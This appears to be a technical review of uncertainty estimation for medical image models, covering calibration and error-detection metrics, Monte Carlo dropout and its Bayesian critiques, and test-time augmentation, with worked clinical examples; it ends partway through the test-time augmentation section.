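# Dropout variational inference, test-time augmentation, conformal prediction and deterministic methods for uncertainty in medical deep learning

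## What does uncertainty mean for a medical image model, and how is an uncertainty score tested?

Uncertainty quantification in medical deep learning measures how far a clinician should trust each prediction a neural network makes. The network takes in a medical image, such as a CT scan or a photograph of the skin, and returns a probability for each possible answer (benign or malignant, relapse or no relapse). Developers usually report how often a network is right across a group of patients, while uncertainty quantification assesses its prediction for a single patient.

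Suppose a network reads the CT scan of a man with a treated tumour and returns a 70% risk that the cancer will come back. His clinician also needs to know whether about seven in ten patients with this score relapse, whether the training data included tumours like his, and whether a second scan, or a network trained on a slightly different group of patients, would have given 70% again or 40%. The score alone doesn't show whether it is based on hundreds of similar cases or none. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning of Radiologic Images* (Faghani, Moassefi and colleagues, 2023) uses "uncertainty" in this sense, with higher uncertainty meaning that the estimated probability is less valid.

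*Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that sorts thymic tumours into low and high risk from two features of the CT image. The dataset had 132 patients from about 14 years of treatment, 100 of them used for training, and the model's accuracy was 75%. The radiologists mainly wanted to know how sure they could be about a new patient, given that the dataset could not be enlarged.

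The usual performance figures describe groups of patients, so they do not show how uncertain a model's prediction is for one patient. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model clears. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not. Both predictive values depend on how common the condition is. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarises performance across all possible cutoffs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. In *UQMIA*, a tutorial for medical imaging researchers, Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a clinical model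 can fail, confident error and indiscriminate caution, and treat confident error as the more dangerous. Clinicians can respond to an uncertain prediction with a second read or a further test, but a confident error gives them no reason to check.

A skin lesion review from July 2026, *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, found that most current tools return a label or a probability but no information on how reliable it is.

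### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data does not remove it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review from April 2026, gives the example of a scan blurred by a patient's movement. Van Daalen and colleagues add CT images that differ because of their reconstruction kernels (the filters that turn raw scanner data into a picture), an uncalibrated weighing scale, and outcomes such as survival that are partly due to chance. Labels are also noisy, because two radiologists may disagree about a lesion and the network learns from whichever reading was recorded. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, counts such disagreement as aleatoric.

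Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data should reduce it. Rare tumour subtypes are the standard clinical example. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier trained on 100 dogs and one cat, which does tolerably on dogs but fails on many cats until someone collects more cats. A hospital with 85 low-risk and 47 high-risk thymic tumours has a milder form of the same problem. Even a large training set can have gaps. If it contains no children, a network trained on it should be least certain about a child.

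The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. When the image is ambiguous, a better scan or a biopsy may settle the case. A network trained on too few patients with a particular tumour type needs data from more of them, and until then a clinician should take over such cases.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that it is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either type depending on the class of model and its inputs. If two tumours look identical on CT but different on PET, the ambiguity is aleatoric for a network that receives only CT, because no number of further CT scans will separate them. Adding PET images to the input removes the ambiguity. Loftus, Shickel and colleagues (2022), in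 *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, accordingly list new kinds of input among the ways to reduce epistemic uncertainty. An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is therefore a property of a particular network with particular inputs, not of the patient.

### From class probabilities to a score

The cheapest uncertainty score comes free with every prediction. The last layer of a classification network produces a raw number z(c) for each class c, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

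p(c) = exp z(c) / Σ exp z(k), with the sum over all classes k.

Softmax confidence is the highest class probability from one ordinary forward pass (one run of the image through the network). For the patient at 70%, it is 0.70. Gheiji and colleagues point out that softmax produces probabilities for any input, including images quite unlike the training data, so a high value does not show that the case is familiar.

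Entropy takes all the classes into account:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), with the sum over all classes c.

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is log 2, or about 0.693. The patient with a predicted probability of 70% has an entropy of 0.611.

A single pass through the network gives one set of probabilities but does not directly show how stable they are. Four families of methods try to estimate uncertainty. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout runs the image through the network many times, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and estimates uncertainty from the average and spread of the results. Test-time augmentation (TTA) keeps the network unchanged but alters the image, for instance by flipping or rotating it, and estimates uncertainty from how much the predictions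 differ. Conformal prediction uses labelled data from patients kept out of training to turn scores into sets of labels that contain the true label at a chosen average rate. Deterministic methods estimate uncertainty from a single network with fixed weights, usually in one forward pass.

Deep ensembles are the common comparator for all four methods. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, that developers train separately from different random starting weights. The average of the networks' outputs is the prediction, and their disagreement is the uncertainty. The different starting weights lead training to distinct solutions, which may fit the known patients about equally well but still disagree on an unusual one. Gillis and Trappenberg state that computing requirements grow linearly, so five networks take five times the training, memory and storage of one.

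MC dropout became the default in medical imaging early on. Loftus and colleagues included 30 studies in their 2022 review of the field, 24 of them on imaging, and MC dropout was the predominant method. Conformal prediction appeared in two of the 24, but neither concerned a patient's diagnosis. One was on microscopy of rat lungs and the other on recognising emotions from sound and video. Much of MC dropout's popularity is probably due to convenience, since many networks already had dropout layers to reduce overfitting and the method requires no other change to training. The range of methods has since widened. *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis*, a review from November 2026, lists deep ensembles and bootstrap resampling alongside MC dropout as ways to select cases for human review, and the skin lesion review adds conformal prediction.

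Any method that yields repeated predictions needs a formula to condense them into one number, and Gillis and Trappenberg treat the choice of method and the choice of formula as largely separate decisions. Let p(t) stand for the probabilities from pass t, T for the number of passes, and p̄ for the average over all passes. The usual measures are:

Variance = (1/T) Σ (p(t) − p̄)², computed for the probability of one class

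Predictive entropy = H(p̄)

Mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ H(p(t))

Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the single passes is the part conventionally counted as aleatoric, and mutual information, the remainder, measures how far the passes disagree and serves as the epistemic part. That last reading presupposes that the passes stand for different networks the training data could equally well have produced. Three invented patients show how the measures come apart:

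| Relapse risk over the passes | Average risk | Predictive entropy | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 every time | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 in half, 0.45 in half | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.063 | 0.168 |
| 0.60 in half, 0.40 in half | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

The patients in the top two rows have the same predicted probability, 70%, and the same predictive entropy. Only the variance and the mutual information distinguish the patient whose passes agree from the one whose passes split between two incompatible answers. The bottom row shows a known weakness of mutual information. Half the passes point to relapse and half to no relapse, yet the mutual information is about an eighth of that in the row above, because every pass is close to undecided. Gillis and Trappenberg report the criticism that mutual information can understate epistemic uncertainty when the passes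 are diffuse but distinct.

### Three tests that can disagree

Loftus and colleagues could not pool their 30 studies in a meta-analysis, partly because the studies measured uncertainty in too many ways. Three tests are now common. Each measures a different property, so a score can pass one and fail another.

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and observed frequencies: of the predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. To measure it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin m, the average confidence conf(m) with the share of correct predictions acc(m). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases n(m) in each bin out of n in total:

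ECE = Σ (n(m)/n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison. The colorectal review gives the example of a model with 90% confidence that is right only 60% of the time, a gap of 0.30, which would mislead any clinician who triages by a probability threshold. ECE depends on the choice of bins, which becomes a serious problem with few patients. If fifty test patients are split equally into ten bins, each bin has only five patients, so its share of correct predictions can only change in steps of 0.2.

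A separate property of an uncertainty score is how well it ranks wrong predictions above correct ones. To measure this, researchers mark each prediction as correct or wrong and compute the AUC for separating the two groups by their uncertainty scores. This error-detection AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 means that the score detects errors no better than chance, and 1 means that every error has a higher uncertainty than every correct prediction. The error-detection AUC is easily confused with the diagnostic AUC, which measures how well the model separates patients with the disease from those without it.

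Selective prediction comes closest to clinical use. The system reports only the predictions that pass an uncertainty cutoff and refers the other patients to a clinician. The retained fraction is the share of patients whose predictions pass. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, set out the standard quantity for a given cutoff:

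Selective risk = wrong predictions retained / all predictions retained

Stricter cutoffs should lower both the risk and the retained fraction. The area under the curve of risk against retained fraction (AURC) summarizes the results in one number, where lower is better.

A simulation in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) shows that a poorly calibrated confidence score can rank errors as well as a calibrated one. Two models were given identical predictions on 10,000 simulated cases. The first model's confidence equalled the true probability of being correct. The second's was 0.9 plus a tenth of that probability, so it never fell below 0.9. The ECE was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, but both had an AUC of 0.82 for error detection because the rescaling preserved the order of the scores. Conversely, a model that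 is right for 80% of patients and assigns each of them a confidence of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, but its score cannot distinguish errors from correct predictions.

Error ranking and selective prediction can also disagree because the underlying models differ in accuracy. A model that errs on 30 of 100 patients and ranks all 30 errors as most uncertain has a perfect error-detection AUC of 1. If the 20 most uncertain patients are referred, 10 errors remain among 80, a selective risk of 12.5%. A model that errs on 10 patients and ranks them at random has an AUC of 0.5, yet after the same number of referrals it should have about 8 errors among 80, or 10%. Patients would be safer with the second model, although its uncertainty score is worthless. Similarly, a deep ensemble may show a better selective curve simply because it is more accurate, as Bernhardt and colleagues warn. The conflict largely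 disappears at equal accuracy. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two models of the same accuracy, one dominates the other on the ROC curve for errors exactly when it dominates on the curve of risk against retained fraction. If the curves cross, the areas under them can still favour different models.

AURC has its own problem on small test sets. At the strict end of the curve only a handful of patients remain, so one error among them produces a very high selective risk. With 50 test patients, a single error at the very top of the confidence ranking adds about 0.090 to the AURC, roughly six times the 0.014 added by the same error in the middle. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the retained errors by all patients instead of by the retained ones. The area under the resulting curve (AUGRC) is the average risk of an undetected error. In the same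 example, the top-ranked error adds only about twice as much to the AUGRC as the one in the middle. Switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

### With two classes, one pass gives one ranking

Many clinical tasks have only two classes, which makes the scores much easier to compare. Let q be the larger of the two probabilities, so that q lies between 0.5 and 1. The softmax confidence is q itself. The margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest probabilities, is 2q − 1. The entropy is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), and its slope, log((1 − q)/q), is negative for every q above 0.5. So as q rises, the margin always rises and the entropy always falls. All three scores therefore put patients in the same order of uncertainty, and they have the same AUC for error detection and the same selective prediction curve.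 *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) reaches this conclusion for the choice of which examples to label next, where the three criteria pick identical cases. *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) approximates entropy as log 2 minus half the squared margin. For the patient at 70%, the margin is 0.40 and the approximation gives 0.613, against a true entropy of 0.611.

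With three classes, the maximum probability, margin and entropy are no longer equivalent measures of uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but a smaller margin, which indicates more uncertainty, and a lower entropy, which indicates less.

Entropy, margin and maximum probability have a limitation when a two-class model uses a cutoff other than 0.50. The thymic tumour model labels a patient high risk at a probability of 0.36 or above, to allow for the smaller number of high-risk patients. A patient at 0.40 is therefore labelled high risk even though the model gives the opposite class a probability of 60%. The three scores still rank patients in the same order, but they all show the greatest uncertainty at 0.50, while the label changes at 0.36. For such a model, distance from the actual cutoff is another score worth trying, and it needs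 no further model runs.

With two classes, predictive entropy over repeated passes also ranks patients exactly as the averaged softmax confidence does, because it depends only on the averaged probability. Any improvement in this measure from MC dropout or TTA must therefore come from averaging changing some patients' probabilities. Variance and mutual information can add new information because they use how much the probabilities vary between passes.

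Any method that needs extra computation therefore has to beat the ranking that the ordinary network already provides. The cancer imaging review describes systems that improve accuracy by more than 8% by referring the 20% of cases with the highest entropy. Referring the 20% with the lowest softmax confidence would also have removed many errors, so only the improvement beyond that counts in favour of the uncertainty method. In 2022 such an improvement was often hard to find. Jaeger, Lüth, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that the plain softmax score performed best overall in their large comparison.

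## How does dropout at test time measure uncertainty?

Dropout began as a way to stop neural networks from overfitting. At each training step, it sets each unit in a layer to zero with a fixed probability, called the dropout rate, so that the network cannot depend on any single unit. Dropout is normally turned off at test time, so every unit is active and the same image always produces the same output.

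MC dropout continues to switch off units at random at test time. With a dropout rate of 0.2, each pass of a CT scan through the network omits a different set of about a fifth of the units. This is easy to program, but it is less obvious why the spread of the results should be related to what the network has failed to learn.

### From a training trick to approximate Bayesian inference

The standard justification comes from Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. It starts from the idea of a Bayesian neural network. An ordinary network has one set of weights, ω. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over sets of weights: a prior p(ω) before training, and a posterior p(ω | D) once the data D are in. If there are few patients, many different sets of weights fit them about equally well and the posterior is wide. The prediction for a new image x averages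 over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω) and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows. Gal and Ghahramani build q out of dropout masks. For each layer,

W = M · diag(z), where each z(j) is 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise.

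Here M is the matrix of trained weights and r is the dropout rate. Setting z(j) to zero deletes one column of M, which switches off one unit. Drawing a set of weights from q therefore means drawing a dropout mask.

The distance between q and the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising

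−E[log p(Y | X, ω)] + KL(q(ω) || p(ω)), with the expectation over weights drawn from q.

The first term is the training loss averaged over random masks, and dropout training estimates it by drawing one mask per case. The second term grows as q moves away from the prior. With a Gaussian prior it reduces approximately to a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which developers know as weight decay. After division by the number of training cases N, the whole expression is the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay of strength

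λ = (1 − r) l² / (2Nτ),

where l is a constant that describes the prior and τ is the precision of the observations, set to 1 for classification. A developer who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has therefore, on this reading, already fitted q. All that remains is to replace the integral with an average over T masks:

p(y = c | x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σ p(y = c | x, ω(t))

Gal and Ghahramani tested the idea on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far from the data, an ordinary dropout network predicted a clearly wrong value with no indication of uncertainty. Repeated predictions from the same network with dropout left on had an equally wrong average, but they varied widely. The amount of spread depended on the activation function, which is the nonlinear step after each layer. With ReLU units, which have no upper limit, the spread kept growing with distance from the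 data. With tanh units, which level off, it stayed bounded.

### Splitting the uncertainty

The spread between masks covers only uncertainty about the weights. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, added the noise in the data. For a task with a numerical answer, their network has a second output, s, which is the logarithm of the noise variance it predicts for that input. The loss for one case is

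½ exp(−s) (y − ŷ)² + ½ s.

A large s reduces the penalty for a wrong answer but adds a separate penalty, so the model learns to predict a large s only for inputs where errors are hard to avoid. No one has to label the images as noisy or clean. The total variance is the variance of the predictions ŷ across passes, which is the epistemic part, plus the average predicted noise variance, which is the aleatoric part. Suppose four passes put a tumour's diameter at 20, 22, 24 and 26 mm, each with a noise variance of 4 mm². The average is 23 mm, the epistemic variance is 5 mm² and the total variance is 9 mm², which gives a standard deviation of 3 mm.

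For classification the usual split is the one between predictive entropy and mutual information. Take a patient whose four dropout passes give relapse probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, and another whose four passes all give 0.6. In bits (logarithms to base 2, so that the maximum for two classes is 1), the results are:

| Relapse risk in the four passes | Average risk | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the passes | Mutual information |
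|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

Only the mutual information separates the two patients, and even for the one with the scattered passes, about five sixths of the entropy counts as aleatoric. Predictive entropy from dropout passes therefore mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and a clinic that uses a cutoff on it will refer patients with ambiguous scans along with patients unlike those in the training set. That may be what the clinic wants, since the model is at risk of error on both groups, but predictive entropy is a poor guide to whether collecting more cases would help.

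### Choices that change the result

**Dropout rate.** In a single layer whose output is a sum of contributions w(j)h(j), with the surviving units scaled up to keep the average constant, the variance over masks is

r/(1 − r) × Σ (w(j)h(j))².

The factor in front is 0.11 at a rate of 0.1, 0.25 at 0.2 and 1 at 0.5. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 on a trained network therefore multiplies this variance by nine, even with no further training. Retraining at the new rate can offset much of the difference, because the weights adapt. Gal and Ghahramani's tanh networks had almost the same uncertainty at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 once training had converged. But in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, a network with four layers of 1,024 units began to underfit at a rate of 0.75 and did not converge at 0.9. Gal also advises higher rates for larger networks.

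The derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but many networks have it only near the output. Gal and Ghahramani's own classifier of handwritten digits used it only before the last layer. In such a network, the earlier layers compute the same features in every pass, so the spread of the predictions cannot reflect uncertainty about whether those features suit the image. Kendall and Gal instead placed dropout after every convolutional layer, at a rate of 0.2, so the whole network must run again for each pass.

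**Number of passes.** Kendall and Gal used 50 passes. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 for their plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the average. If the predictions for one patient vary as much as 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, the standard error of their average is about 0.07 after 10 passes, 0.05 after 20 and 0.03 after 50. A patient close to a cutoff can therefore fall on the other side of it when the same model is rerun on the same scan. With few passes, the estimates of variance and mutual information are also too low on average. More passes reduce these sampling errors but cannot correct a badly chosen q.

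Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance. During training it takes these from the current batch of images, and at test time from stored averages. In common software, one command switches both dropout and batch normalisation to training mode. If a developer uses it to turn dropout back on at test time, each patient's result depends on which other patients are in the batch. Switching only the dropout layers to training mode avoids this, because batch normalisation keeps using the stored averages.

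### Is MC dropout Bayesian?

A Bayesian posterior narrows as evidence accumulates, but the dropout distribution need not if the dropout rate is fixed. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) credits this objection to Osband (2016), and *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) turned it into a short proof. The dropout loss is an average over the training cases plus a penalty on the weights. Copying every case 100 times doesn't change the average, so the best weights stay the same. The masks also follow the same distribution, so the spread of the predictions is identical. A Bayesian posterior would become far narrower, because the copies would count as 100 times as much evidence.

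Osband and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat contrived. It also holds the weight decay constant, while in Gal and Ghahramani's formula λ falls as N grows. But the linear regression formulas in *Deep Insights* show that the problem remains even when λ falls. For a model with one weight whose true value is 1, inputs with an average squared size of 1, and noise with a variance of 1, a fixed dropout rate of 0.2 gives predictions for an input of 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.40, whether there are 100 cases or 10,000. Under the exact posterior, the standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.01.

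In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, medical imaging researchers Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) also object to the shape of q. A model with ten weights has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible masks, so q consists of 1,024 separate points. In their regression test, none of these points was the true model, so q gave the true model zero probability. The positions of the points also give no information about the data, because they all come from a single weight vector with some entries set to zero. The user picks the dropout rate, often for accuracy, and a rate of zero gives an ordinary network. They conclude that MC dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating its posterior.

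In practice, the zero probability is the least serious of these problems. A deep ensemble of five networks also puts all its probability on a few models, and the disagreement among them can still be useful. The dependence on the dropout rate is more serious because it affects the size of every uncertainty estimate a clinician would see.

Experiments conflict on whether the spread grows where data are missing. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted models to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve, with a gap in the middle of the range. They compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process, which places a probability distribution directly over curves, and with a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled by a more exact method. Both comparators became less certain in the gap and beyond the edges of the data. The dropout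 network, with two layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15, had nearly the same spread everywhere. This contradicts the carbon dioxide result, where the ReLU network's spread did grow. Gal and Ghahramani used four or five layers of 1,024 units, and *Deep Insights* reports that larger networks give better uncertainty estimates far from the data, so size may explain part of the difference. A clinical team cannot assume either behaviour without testing its own network.

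Djupskås and colleagues got a profile much closer to the Bayesian one by combining dropout networks trained from different random starting points. This amounts to a deep ensemble, which requires extra training. The result fits Gillis and Trappenberg's assessment that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from networks that have reached separate solutions, which dropout masks on one trained network cannot provide.

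### Tuned and adaptive rates

One reply to Osband's objection is that the spread in a deep network can vary even at a fixed dropout rate, because the weights can still change. When Kendall and Gal increased the training set for a depth-estimation task from a quarter of the images to all of them, with the rate kept at 0.2, the epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 2.78 and the aleatoric variance stayed close to 0.5. This shows that the spread can shrink with more data, but not that it shrinks at the right speed or towards zero.

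A stronger reply is to let the data determine the rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a defect. With r fixed, the only way for a network to reduce its epistemic uncertainty is to shrink its weights, and it needs those weights to fit the data. Their method therefore treats the rate of each layer as another quantity to learn. The KL term now includes the entropy of the on/off switches, which favours rates near 0.5, especially in large layers. The data term favours low rates and gains weight as N grows. An on/off switch has no gradient, so training replaces it with a smooth value between 0 and 1:

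z̃ = sigmoid[(log r − log(1 − r) + log u − log(1 − u)) / t]

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and z̃ is the degree to which a unit is dropped. A small temperature t keeps z̃ close to 0 or 1 most of the time.

In a test on a noisy straight line, the learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 in every layer with 10 data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty fell too. *Deep Insights* proves that for linear regression the best rate goes to zero with unlimited data, which answers the objection in principle. But 10,000 points determine a line's two unknowns almost perfectly, and the learned rates were still far from zero. Osband and colleagues note that the method has no guarantee of how fast it converges or how far it is from exact inference.

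Learning the dropout rate can also produce a poor rate. In one set of experiments in *Deep Insights*, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the variational objective than no dropout, although the network without dropout assigned higher probability to the test data. One suggested cause is that the prior dominates when there is too little data for the size of the network, as is usual in a small clinical study. Comparing several rates on validation patients is cruder, but it directly measures how well each one works.

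Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-In*, set the rate separately for each layer and each image after training has finished. Their algorithm works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Apply dropout to the layer at the current rate.
2. Estimate how much information about the layer's original output survives.
3. Lower the rate if the loss of information exceeds a chosen threshold, and raise it otherwise.
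4. Repeat until the loss is close to the threshold or a maximum number of rounds is reached, then move to the next layer.

Rate-In needs no labels, so a hospital could run it on new patients. On prostate MRI, Zeevi and colleagues compared it with constant dropout at rates from 1% to 16%. At the higher rates, constant dropout spread uncertainty across the image, while Rate-In kept it concentrated along tissue boundaries, where errors are likely. However, Rate-In takes extra computing time, and information is difficult to estimate in layers with thousands of values.

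Rate-In does not settle the Bayesian dispute. Someone now has to choose the threshold, and the algorithm does not use the number of training patients. Rate-In controls how much a mask damages the features of an image, which is a sensible way to keep noise from swamping the prediction, but it does not measure how many other networks would have fitted the training data.

### Does the spread find errors in brain tumour scans?

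A method with a doubtful derivation may still rank errors well. Two recent studies tested this on brain tumour segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an MRI scan as tumour or not. They appear to reach opposite conclusions.

In *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty–Error Correlation*, Saumya B (2025) measured how well the variance across dropout passes at each pixel correlated with whether the pixel was wrong. The data were 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, and the network was a U-Net, the standard design for segmentation, with a dropout rate of 0.3 and 50 passes per image. Saumya B trained it four times, once without data augmentation and once each with flipped, rotated and rescaled images. The Pearson correlation was between 0.30 and 0.38, and the Spearman (rank) correlation was between 0.11 and 0.12. Along the predicted tumour boundary, both were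 close to zero, at most 0.05. Saumya B concludes that the variance offers limited help in locating errors.

For the image as a whole, that conclusion is probably too harsh. Tumour made up about 1.7% of the pixels, and the network trained without augmentation had a precision of 0.856 and a recall of 0.779. Together these figures imply that only about 0.6% of all pixels were wrong. When a share e of the pixels is wrong and the uncertainty scores have no ties,

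Spearman correlation = √(12e(1 − e)) × (error-detection AUC − 0.5).

With e at 0.006, even a perfect ranking of errors reaches a correlation of only about 0.13. The observed 0.11 to 0.12 would correspond to an error-detection AUC above 0.9. This conversion is rough because the share of wrong pixels differs between images, but it suggests that the correlation was low mostly because errors were rare.

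The weak correlation at the boundary is harder to explain away, because errors are common there and a useful score could correlate with them much more strongly. The score probably fails because the predicted boundary runs where the average probability crosses 0.5, so all the pixels along it are uncertain and the variance does little to separate the wrong ones from the rest.

In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) tested two networks on 126 patients from BraTS21, a public collection of brain tumour scans. They added dropout to a pretrained SegResNet only at test time, and trained a U-Net variant with dropout, as the theory requires. Both networks used 20 passes, a dropout rate of 0.2 and frozen normalisation layers. Dropout changed the average Dice score, which measures overlap with the expert's outline on a scale from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01.

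The error-detection AUC of predictive entropy was 0.977 for the SegResNet and 0.975 for the U-Net variant. Mutual information did about equally well, at 0.981 and 0.969. These results are compatible with Saumya B's correlations, although they look far better, because errors are rare and most of the image in both studies is easy background. Wong and colleagues report that 98.5% of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) had a predicted probability below 0.05. A score can therefore reach a high AUC largely by marking the area around the tumour as less certain than healthy tissue far away. The entropy of one ordinary pass would also make much of this distinction, and these figures don't show how much dropout adds.

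The entropy was also related to segmentation accuracy at the patient level. Among the quarter of patients with the highest SegResNet entropy, the median Dice score for the whole tumour was 0.835, compared with 0.925 in the quarter with the lowest. A clinic could use the entropy to decide which patients' outlines to check first.

The U-Net variant failed on the enhancing tumour, the part that takes up contrast agent and matters most for treatment. Its Dice score there was 0.714, against 0.918 for the SegResNet, yet its average entropy was only 0.054, against 0.336. Entropy was as low in patients whose enhancing tumour it outlined badly as in those it outlined well, so no entropy cutoff would have caught the bad outlines. Wong and colleagues also report an ECE of 0.915 for this region, which is hard to reconcile with the Dice score because, if a probability of 0.5 separates tumour from background,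 an overlap of 0.714 allows an ECE of at most about 0.72. The near-zero entropy is stronger evidence of overconfidence. It occurred in the network whose dropout matched the theory, but the two networks also differed in design, training and accuracy, so the comparison cannot show that training with dropout was the cause.

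## How does test-time augmentation measure uncertainty?

TTA varies the image instead of the network. It grew out of training augmentation, in which developers enlarge a small training set with altered copies of its images, such as flipped or rotated ones. TTA makes similar copies of a new patient's image and runs the network on each. If mirroring a scan changes the predicted risk of relapse from 70% to 45%, a clinician has reason to doubt both figures.

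The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a transformation, such as a rotation by 5 degrees, either at random or from a fixed list.
2. Apply it to the image.
3. Run the altered image through the network.
4. If the output is itself an image, such as a tumour outline, undo the transformation on the output so that it lines up with the original scan.
5. Repeat with other transformations, then average the results and measure their spread.

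For segmentation with a network f and transformations τ(1) to τ(K), the averaged prediction is

p̄(x) = (1/K) Σ τ(k)⁻¹[f(τ(k)[x])]

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) applies this formula to blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The list has six entries: the unchanged image, a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, and rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. These transformations only move pixels, whereas a rotation by 5 degrees requires interpolating between them, which slightly blurs the image. A fixed list also gives the same uncertainty each time for the same image, unlike random transformations and dropout masks.

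A classifier outputs probabilities for the whole image, so the transformations don't have to be reversed before its predictions are compared. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) describes a system that looks for several diseases in a chest radiograph. It runs a network on five fixed versions of each image (the original, a horizontal flip and slight rotations) and passes the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities for each disease to a second model. If the five probabilities for one disease are 0.72, 0.70, 0.75, 0.48 and 0.70, the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Without the 0.48, the standard deviation would be only 0.02. If the flipped version produces the outlier for patient after patient, the large standard deviations probably come from a fault in the network rather than from ambiguous radiographs.

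TTA needs no retraining, dropout layers or extra data, and takes one forward pass per augmented version of the input. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) attributes its popularity in medical imaging partly to the field's already heavy use of augmentation in training.

### The image acquisition model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, gave TTA a probabilistic basis. They treat a scan as one of many images that a scanner could have produced of the same anatomy:

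X = T_β(X₀) + e

Here X₀ is the underlying image in some position, T_β is a spatial transformation with parameters β (such as the angle of rotation), e is noise, and X is the scan the network receives. The underlying image is therefore X₀ = T_β⁻¹(X − e).

Nobody knows β and e for a particular scan, so Wang and colleagues assign them prior distributions. A fetal brain can point in any direction on an MRI slice, so its angle is uniform between 0 and 360 degrees. The scale is uniform between 0.8 and 1.2, a flip along each axis has a probability of 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on normalised images. Each random draw n then produces one prediction:

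y(n) = T_β(n)(f(T_β(n)⁻¹(X − e(n))))

The network receives one possible version of the underlying image, and the outer transformation maps its prediction back to the scan's position. Repeating this with new random draws approximates a distribution of predictions. The final label of each pixel is the majority vote, and its uncertainty is the entropy of the vote shares. If the network labels a pixel as brain in 15 of 20 versions, the entropy is 0.562.

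This vote entropy measures only disagreement. If all 20 versions give a pixel a probability of 0.55, the vote is unanimous and the vote entropy is zero, although the predictive entropy would be 0.688. A single vote has zero entropy, so the vote entropy equals the mutual information computed from labels instead of probabilities.

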